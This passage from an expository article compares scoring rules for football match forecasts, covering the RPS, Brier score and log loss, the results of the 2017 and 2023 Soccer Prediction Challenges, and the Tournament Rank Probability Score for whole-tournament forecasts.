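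Some researchers still leave the RPS out. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues for the logarithmic score because it is tied to what bookmakers pay. If two bookmakers with no margin offer odds of 2.00 and 2.20 on the result that occurs, the second pays 1.1 times as much, and their scores differ by the logarithm of 1.1. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) uses the Brier score and the linear score, which is the average probability given to the actual results and is not proper.

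Even scores with the same name can differ. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's "log loss" treats the home win, draw and away win as three yes-or-no questions and averages their logarithmic scores. A uniform forecast gets 0.637 on this measure and 1.099 on the usual log loss. Unlike the usual log loss, this measure is not local.

Their comparison is the best test of whether the choice of scoring rule matters, because it covers so many matches. The three goals models in the table use the same predictions of each side's goals and differ only in how they turn those predictions into probabilities. In the Markov version, a side's scoring rate changes with the current match score.

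| Model, 311,152 club matches | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Glicko ratings | 0.58365 | 0.59699 | 0.20351 |
| Goals model, Markov | 0.58357 | 0.59725 | 0.20356 |
| Goals model, Dixon–Coles | 0.58363 | 0.59730 | 0.20357 |
| Goals model, independent Poisson | 0.58390 | 0.59762 | 0.20363 |
| Elo ratings | 0.59111 | 0.60611 | 0.20722 |
| Average of Glicko and Markov | 0.58027 | 0.59319 | 0.20168 |

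The best single model depends on the score. The Markov model is best on log loss, and the Glicko ratings are best on the Brier score and the RPS. But the first four models are nearly equal, and the 95% interval for the difference in log loss between the Glicko and Markov models runs from −0.0004 to 0.0005. The important findings are the same under all three scores: Elo is clearly the worst, and averaging the two best models beats either of them.

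The models' rankings differed more from score to score on the 592 national-team matches in World Cups and continental championships. The Glicko ratings were well ahead on every score, but Elo was last of the five models on log loss, fourth on the Brier score and second on the RPS.

| Model, 592 final-tournament matches | Twice the RPS | Squared error on the draw | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo ratings | 0.3840 | 0.2110 | 0.5950 |
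| Goals model, Markov | 0.3903 | 0.2044 | 0.5947 |

Elo forecast home and away wins better than the Markov model but forecast draws worse, and the two differences almost cancel in the Brier score. One likely reason for the weaker draw forecasts is that Elo's draw probability depends only on the ratings gap and home advantage, while the Markov model also accounts for how many goals the match is likely to produce, and low-scoring matches are drawn more often.

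The reversal could still be due to chance. Elo's RPS is better than the Markov model's by 0.0032. If the difference between two forecasters' scores varied from match to match as much as it did in Serie A, the standard error of the average difference over 592 matches would be about 0.0023.

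## International prediction competitions

Researchers who test a model on past matches already know the results, and can keep adjusting the model until it does well on them. A competition prevents this by collecting every forecast before kick-off, and it scores them all on the same fixtures. Two international contests, in 2017 and 2023, worked this way and used the RPS as the official score for probabilities.

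### The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge

Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues (2018) describe the 2017 contest, which they organised, in *The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning*. Entrants received the dates, teams and scores of 216,743 matches from 52 leagues in 35 countries, and had to give probabilities for 206 future matches. They could use no other data, because the organisers wanted to find out how well matches can be predicted from the most widely available facts about football.

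The final data came out on 22 March and the deadline was midnight on 30 March. Many leagues had stopped for World Cup qualifiers, so entrants had about a week to finish their models without new league results. No team appeared in more than one of the matches. The organisers had chosen 223 fixtures but dropped 17 that did not go ahead as planned.

The ranking used the average RPS. Dubitzky and colleagues rejected the Brier score because it gives the forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) the same score after a home win, an argument Constantinou and Fenton had made with their fourth benchmark match. Nine teams submitted forecasts. The organisers also entered two models of their own, out of competition, and added two reference forecasts that used only past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins.

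| Entry | Average RPS | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, nearest neighbours (out of competition) | 0.2054 | 51.9% |
| Hubáček and colleagues | 0.2063 | 52.4% |
| Constantinou | 0.2083 | 51.5% |
| Tsokos and colleagues | 0.2087 | 53.9% |
| Organisers, boosted trees (out of competition) | 0.2149 | 50.5% |
| Team HEM | 0.2177 | 46.6% |
| Reference: frequencies in each league | 0.2255 | 45.1% |
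| Team EB | 0.2258 | 48.5% |
| Reference: frequencies in all leagues | 0.2261 | 45.1% |
| Team LJ (submitted late) | 0.2313 | 41.3% |
| Team AT | 0.3981 | 38.8% |
| Team LHE | 0.4515 | 34.0% |
| Team EDS | 0.4515 | 35.9% |

The last three averages probably come from entrants who submitted picks instead of probabilities. A forecast that gives one result 100% scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total for 206 such forecasts must be a multiple of 0.5. These three entries total 82, 93 and 93, to within rounding. Forecasting a certain draw in every match would have averaged 0.369, which is better than all three.

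### The leading models

The organisers' best model gave each team four ratings, for attack and defence at home and away, and updated them after every match based on the difference between actual and predicted goals. These Berrar ratings later came first in Hubáček's comparison of nine models. To forecast a match, the model found the 70 past matches whose teams' ratings were most similar to those of the two teams playing, and used the shares of home wins, draws and away wins among them as its probabilities. For example, 35 home wins, 20 draws and 15 away wins would give a forecast of (0.50, 0.29, 0.21).

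This method is called k-nearest neighbours. The noise from using only 70 matches adds about 0.003 to the expected RPS, and noise from a small number of simulations also increases it. The organisers later tried 248 neighbours, which should reduce the increase to less than 0.001, but the new version scored 0.2059 on the 206 Challenge matches, slightly worse than the original.

*Evaluating soccer match prediction models* (Yeung, Bunker and colleagues, 2024) summarises the methods of the three official prizewinners. Hubáček's team used two kinds of rating as inputs. Pi-ratings estimate the goal difference a team would achieve against an average opponent, with separate values for home and away matches. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, rates a team highly if it does well against other highly rated teams. The team then turned the ratings into probabilities with gradient-boosted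 trees, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their winning version ignored the order of the possible results (win, draw, loss).

Constantinou's model, Dolores, used a modified pi-rating that gave more weight to the result and less to the margin of victory, and added a measure of recent form. A Bayesian network, a model of variables linked by conditional probabilities, converted the two teams' ratings into a forecast. Because the network learned from ratings rather than team names, it could forecast a match using data from matches anywhere in the world, even if neither team had played in any of them.

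Tsokos and colleagues compared goals models with Bradley–Terry models, which calculate the probability of a win from the two sides' strengths. They entered the model that had done best on past matches.

Tsokos and colleagues had the most correct picks of these four entries, 111 against the organisers' 107, but the worst RPS. The two measures can easily disagree, because changing a forecast from (0.37, 0.25, 0.38) to (0.38, 0.25, 0.37) before a home win gains a correct pick but improves the RPS for that match by only 0.010. Four such changes would improve the average over 206 matches by only 0.0002, whereas the organisers' lead over Tsokos and colleagues was 0.0033. A forecaster can easily gain several correct picks this way and still have a worse average RPS by being too confident, or too cautious, in the other matches.

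### How much of the 2017 ranking was luck

Dubitzky and colleagues do not test whether the gaps between entrants are statistically significant. For a rough test, we can use the standard deviation of the single-match score difference between the goals model and the closing odds in Serie A, which is 0.055. This gives a standard error of 0.0038 over 206 matches.

| Comparison | Gap in RPS | Gap in standard errors |
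|---|---|---|
| Organisers and Hubáček's team | 0.0009 | 0.2 |
| Hubáček's team and Constantinou | 0.0020 | 0.5 |
| Organisers and Tsokos and colleagues | 0.0033 | 0.9 |

None of these gaps is distinguishable from chance. Even if the organisers' model really were better than that of Hubáček's team by 0.0009, it would finish behind in about 41% of contests of this size. A contest would need about 10,000 matches to give it a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

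The standard error would be smaller if the entrants' forecasts were more alike than the two in Serie A. If two entrants' home-win and away-win probabilities typically differed by three percentage points, the standard error would be about 0.0017, and a gap of 0.0033 would be almost two standard errors. But the organisers' forecasts are unlikely to have been that close to anyone else's, because estimating probabilities from 70 neighbours leaves a random error of about six percentage points in the home-win probability alone.

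The leading entries showed some skill. Hubáček's team beat the league frequencies by 0.0192 in RPS. The score difference is noisier when two forecasts are this far apart, and its standard error here is roughly 0.008, so the lead is a little over two standard errors.

The top four scores were close, with a mean RPS of 0.2072, and Dubitzky and colleagues speculated that this was near the limit of predictability for such data. Similar averages on the same matches are weak evidence for a limit, because the standard error of each average, about 0.006, is much larger than the spread among them.

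In later work on the same data, Yeung and colleagues report that a model with plain Elo ratings scored 0.2035, better than every entry in the contest, and that probabilities from bookmakers' odds scored 0.2020. They also cite two studies by Razali and colleagues, which obtained 0.1925 with boosted trees and 0.1956 with a neural network, both using pi-ratings.

The last two figures should be read with caution because Razali and colleagues worked after the results were known. An RPS of 0.1925 would be better than the bookmakers' by 0.0095, a larger margin than the odds had over the goals model in Serie A. It would be remarkable for a model that uses only past scores to do this in advance, and no entrant in the next contest came close.

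### The 2023 Challenge

Six years later, the organisers ran a larger contest, which Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024) describe in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*. It covered 736 fixtures in 44 leagues, and forecasts were due by 13 April 2023, the day before the first matches. After schedule changes, 714 matches were scored. The organisers supplied 302,691 past results, and this time entrants could add any other public data.

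The 2023 Soccer Prediction Challenge had two tasks, forecasting the exact score of each match and giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. The contest website listed both as compulsory, but Berrar and colleagues say that entrants had to attempt at least one. The leaderboards include 26 models for exact scores and 28 for probabilities.

The probability leaderboard ranks entries by average RPS and includes a forecast from bookmakers' odds. The organisers averaged the odds of about 13 bookmakers per match and removed the margin by basic normalisation. They also included four reference models that used only simple statistics. The baseline models start from the two teams' records. For example, the probability of a home win is the average of the home side's share of wins and the away side's share of defeats. If the home side has won 50% of its matches and the away side has lost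 30%, the probability is 40%.

| Place | Forecast | Average RPS | Finished by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bookmakers' odds | 0.2063 | – |
| 4 | Organisers' neural network | 0.2113 | No |
| 6 | Organisers' nearest neighbours | 0.2117 | Yes |
| 13 | Organisers' ordinal forest | 0.2150 | Yes |
| 20 | Yeung and colleagues | 0.2195 | Yes |
| 21 | Baseline, current season | 0.2199 | Yes |
| 23 | Baseline, all seasons | 0.2234 | Yes |
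| 24 | Null model, all seasons | 0.2238 | Yes |
| 25 | Null model, current season | 0.2242 | Yes |

The bookmakers' skill score against the weakest reference model is 1 − 0.2063/0.2242, or 8.0%. The organisers' neural network had a skill score of 5.8%, almost three-quarters of the bookmakers' improvement, using only past match scores. The bookmakers' RPS of 0.2063 happens to equal the average of Hubáček's team in 2017, but the two were calculated on different matches.

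Berrar and colleagues list only their own models and the reference forecasts, and the missing ranks belong to the other teams. The best official entrant was therefore almost certainly the second-placed model, whose RPS was between 0.2063 and 0.2113. No model on the leaderboard did better than the odds.

Yeung and colleagues report finishing 16th, but their RPS of 0.2195 ranks 20th on the organisers' list, between models with 0.2186 and 0.2199. The 16th place leaves out four organisers' models that ranked higher but missed the deadline, and still counts the bookmakers and three organisers' models that met it. Among the 14 entries from teams other than the organisers, Yeung and colleagues came 12th.

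A live contest is a harder test than predicting matches held back from training. One entry combined a neural network designed for time series with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. On held-back matches, it outperformed every published model from the 2017 Challenge. In the contest, it was only 0.0004 better than a baseline that used just the teams' records for the current season.

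With 714 matches, the standard error of the difference between two forecasters falls to about 0.0021, again assuming the standard deviation from Serie A. The bookmakers led the organisers' network by 0.0050, or 2.4 standard errors, so their advantage was probably real. The gap of 0.0004 between the organisers' network and their nearest-neighbour model was too small to show which was better. The nearest-neighbour model beat Yeung and colleagues by 0.0078, which would be about 2.5 standard errors even if the two forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points.

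### The order of the results in the organisers' models

The organisers used the RPS to train some of their models as well as to rank them. Their neural network had only 24 parameters for each league and took six measures of the two teams' past performance as inputs. They trained it by minimising the RPS, repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, and averaged the resulting parameter values.

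The organisers also used the RPS to train an ordinal forest, a large set of decision trees designed for ordered outcomes. It scored 0.2150, much worse than they had expected. They suggest that the way they ordered exact scores may have been at fault, since there is no obvious ranking of, for example, 2–5, 1–4 and 0–3.

Berrar and colleagues' worst model was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every input as independent evidence. With 18 inputs it scored 0.2689, worse than the uniform forecast would score in any league with a normal share of draws. They think the main reason is probably that the classifier ignores the order of win, draw and loss.

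In Berrar and colleagues' own experiments, the same classifier scored 0.2155 with just three of the 18 inputs, although it still ignored the order. The 18 inputs overlap heavily, so with all of them the classifier counted the same evidence many times and became overconfident. Berrar and colleagues also mention this problem, and it explains the results better than the ignored order does.

### Exact scores and a different winner

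The organisers ranked the exact-score forecasts by root-mean-square error (RMSE). For each match, they squared the errors in the home and away sides' goals and added the two. The RMSE is the square root of the average of these sums over all matches. If a match ends 1–1, the sum is 1 for a forecast of 2–1 and 5 for a forecast of 3–0. Entrants could forecast only whole numbers of goals.

The bookmakers ranked first on probabilities but 14th of 26 on exact scores, with an RMSE of 1.743. All four simple reference models did better, with RMSEs between 1.665 and 1.686. Berrar and colleagues say this is difficult to explain.

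A likely reason is that the bookmakers' forecast was the score with the shortest odds, which is the most probable score. The RMSE tends to be lower for forecasts close to the average number of goals, which can differ from the most probable score. Suppose the home side scores 1.9 goals on average and the away side 0.9, and both goal counts follow independent Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of rare events.

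| Forecast | Probability of being exactly right | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 11.6% | 2.10 |
| 2–1 | 9.9% | 1.68 |

The most probable score is 1–0, but 2–1 has a much better RMSE because it is closer to the average numbers of goals. The organisers' neural network for exact scores came fourth. It predicted decimal numbers of goals and rounded them, which suits the RMSE. The bookmakers would probably have done much better if their odds had first been converted to average goals.

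Mendes-Neves and colleagues criticise the RMSE for encouraging a safe forecast of 1–1. About 85% of home sides and 90% of away sides in their data scored between zero and two goals. Within that range, a forecast of one goal is never wrong by more than one, while a forecast of zero or two can be wrong by two, which counts four times as much because the RMSE squares errors. Forecasting 1–1 for every match gave an RMSE of 1.68 on their data. Their entry in the contest had an RMSE of 1.70 and an RPS of 0.216.

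They found the same conflict between the most probable score and the average in their tests. With all four methods they tried, the median number of goals in their simulations gave a better RMSE than the most common score. They still chose the most common score because they considered the mean absolute error the fairer measure, and the results on that measure were mixed.

The RPS does not force this kind of choice, because a forecaster can state all three probabilities instead of reducing them to one answer.

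### Scoring a forecast of a whole tournament

Some contests ask for a forecast of an entire tournament before it begins. Newspapers often judge such forecasts by whether the favourite won. A forecast that made Germany the favourite for the 2018 World Cup, with a 13.5% chance of winning, might have looked foolish when Germany went out in the first round, even though the forecast gave Germany an 86.5% chance of not winning.

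Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, propose the Tournament Rank Probability Score (TRPS) for this purpose. They argue that scoring each match separately would not work as well because forecasters could update their probabilities during the tournament. Some competitions, such as the Tour de France, also have no matches to score.

The TRPS applies the RPS to each team's final position and averages over the teams. The forecaster gives each team a probability for every possible rank, such as first, second, or third to fourth. With T teams and R ranks:

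TRPS = 1/T × Σ over teams [ 1/(R − 1) × Σ (Xᵣ − Oᵣ)², summed over r = 1, …, R − 1 ]

Here Xᵣ is the forecast probability that the team finishes in rank r or better, and Oᵣ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. As with the RPS, a lower score is better.

Ekstrøm and colleagues give an example with four teams and three ranks: first, second, and third to fourth. Suppose A finishes first, B second, and C and D share the last rank.

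| Team | Forecast (1st, 2nd, 3rd–4th) | Running totals of the forecast | Running totals of the result | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.065 |
| B | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.1, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.085 |
| C | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0.050 |
| D | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0.050 |

The TRPS is the average of the last column, 0.0625. A forecaster who was certain of the correct order would score 0. If B had won and A had come second, the certain forecaster would score 0.25 and the cautious one 0.2125. A flat forecast, which gives every team the same chances, would score 0.219 in both cases, which is better than the certain forecaster's score when B wins.

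Like the RPS, the TRPS is sensitive to distance. In another example by Ekstrøm and colleagues, a forecast for four teams correctly identifies the top two and the bottom two but favours the wrong order within each pair. It gives a 25% chance to the position where each team finishes. A flat forecast also gives 25% to every position, so the logarithmic score rates the two equally. The TRPS is 0.188 for the informed forecast and 0.208 for the flat one.

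The score can also give some ranks more weight than others. Putting all the weight on first place reduces it to the squared errors in the teams' predicted chances of winning. With equal weights, much of the score depends on the predictions for weaker teams, because most teams in a knockout tournament go out early.

One limitation of the TRPS is that it scores each team separately. Two forecasts that agree on each team's chances get the same TRPS, even if only one accounts for two strong teams being likely to meet early, when one of them must go out. Anyone estimating the probability of a particular final needs that information.

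### How well the TRPS separates forecasts

Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated 10,000 tournaments for each of several formats. They compared a forecast based on the teams' true strengths with a flat forecast and a confident one. The confident forecast used the correct order of the teams' strengths and gave each team a 100% chance of finishing in the corresponding place. The results below are for teams of fairly similar strength.

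| Format | True strengths | Flat | Confident | True strengths beat flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, 8 teams | 0.129 | 0.18 | 0.255 | 85% |
| Knockout, 32 teams | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.165 | 96% |
| League, 32 teams, home and away | 0.052 | 0.17 | 0.077 | 100% |

In the knockout tournaments, the confident forecaster did worse than the flat forecast despite ranking the teams correctly, because one defeat eliminates a team and the best team often loses. The final table of a long league season reflects the teams' strength much better, so the score penalises confident forecasts less.

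The simulations also show that a single short tournament is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A forecaster who knows the exact strength of all eight teams loses to a completely uninformed one about one time in seven. Two well-informed forecasters would be much harder to tell apart.

Ekstrøm and colleagues rescored the entries in an online prediction contest for the 2018 World Cup that had originally used a weighted logarithmic score. The 32 teams fell into seven ranks, from the winner to the teams eliminated in the group stage.

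| Forecast | TRPS | Weighted TRPS | Weighted logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstrøm, using bookmakers' odds | 0.086 | 0.153 | 0.367 |
| Groll and colleagues, random forest | 0.089 | 0.157 | 0.365 |
| Groll and colleagues, version submitted later | 0.090 | 0.159 | 0.371 |
| Ekstrøm, using Elo ratings | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.421 |
| Flat | 0.120 | 0.214 | 0.455 |

The random forest of Groll and colleagues had the best logarithmic score, but the forecast from bookmakers' odds had the best TRPS. Ekstrøm and colleagues explain that the odds forecast had given high probabilities to Germany, Brazil and Spain, which all did badly, and that the logarithmic score penalised this more than the TRPS did. The two forecasts were very close on both scores, and one tournament cannot show which method is better. The average of the two forecasts had a TRPS of 0.085, slightly better than either alone.

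Like RPS values from different leagues, TRPS values from different tournaments are not comparable. The score of a flat forecast depends only on the format, so it is known before the first match. It was 0.120 for the 2018 World Cup, which had 32 teams, and 0.111 for the 2026 World Cup, which had 48 teams and eight ranks because of an extra knockout round.

### Contests with other rules

A contest on the 2016 European Championship, mentioned by Dubitzky and colleagues, used another way to avoid the problem of updating. Before the tournament began, entrants had to give probabilities for a win, a draw and a defeat in all 276 possible pairings of the 24 teams. The organisers then scored only the pairings that took place. This allows a forecast made in advance to be scored match by match, but most of the probabilities are never scored.

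The two comparisons of language models at the 2026 World Cup resembled contests too, and neither used the RPS as its main score.
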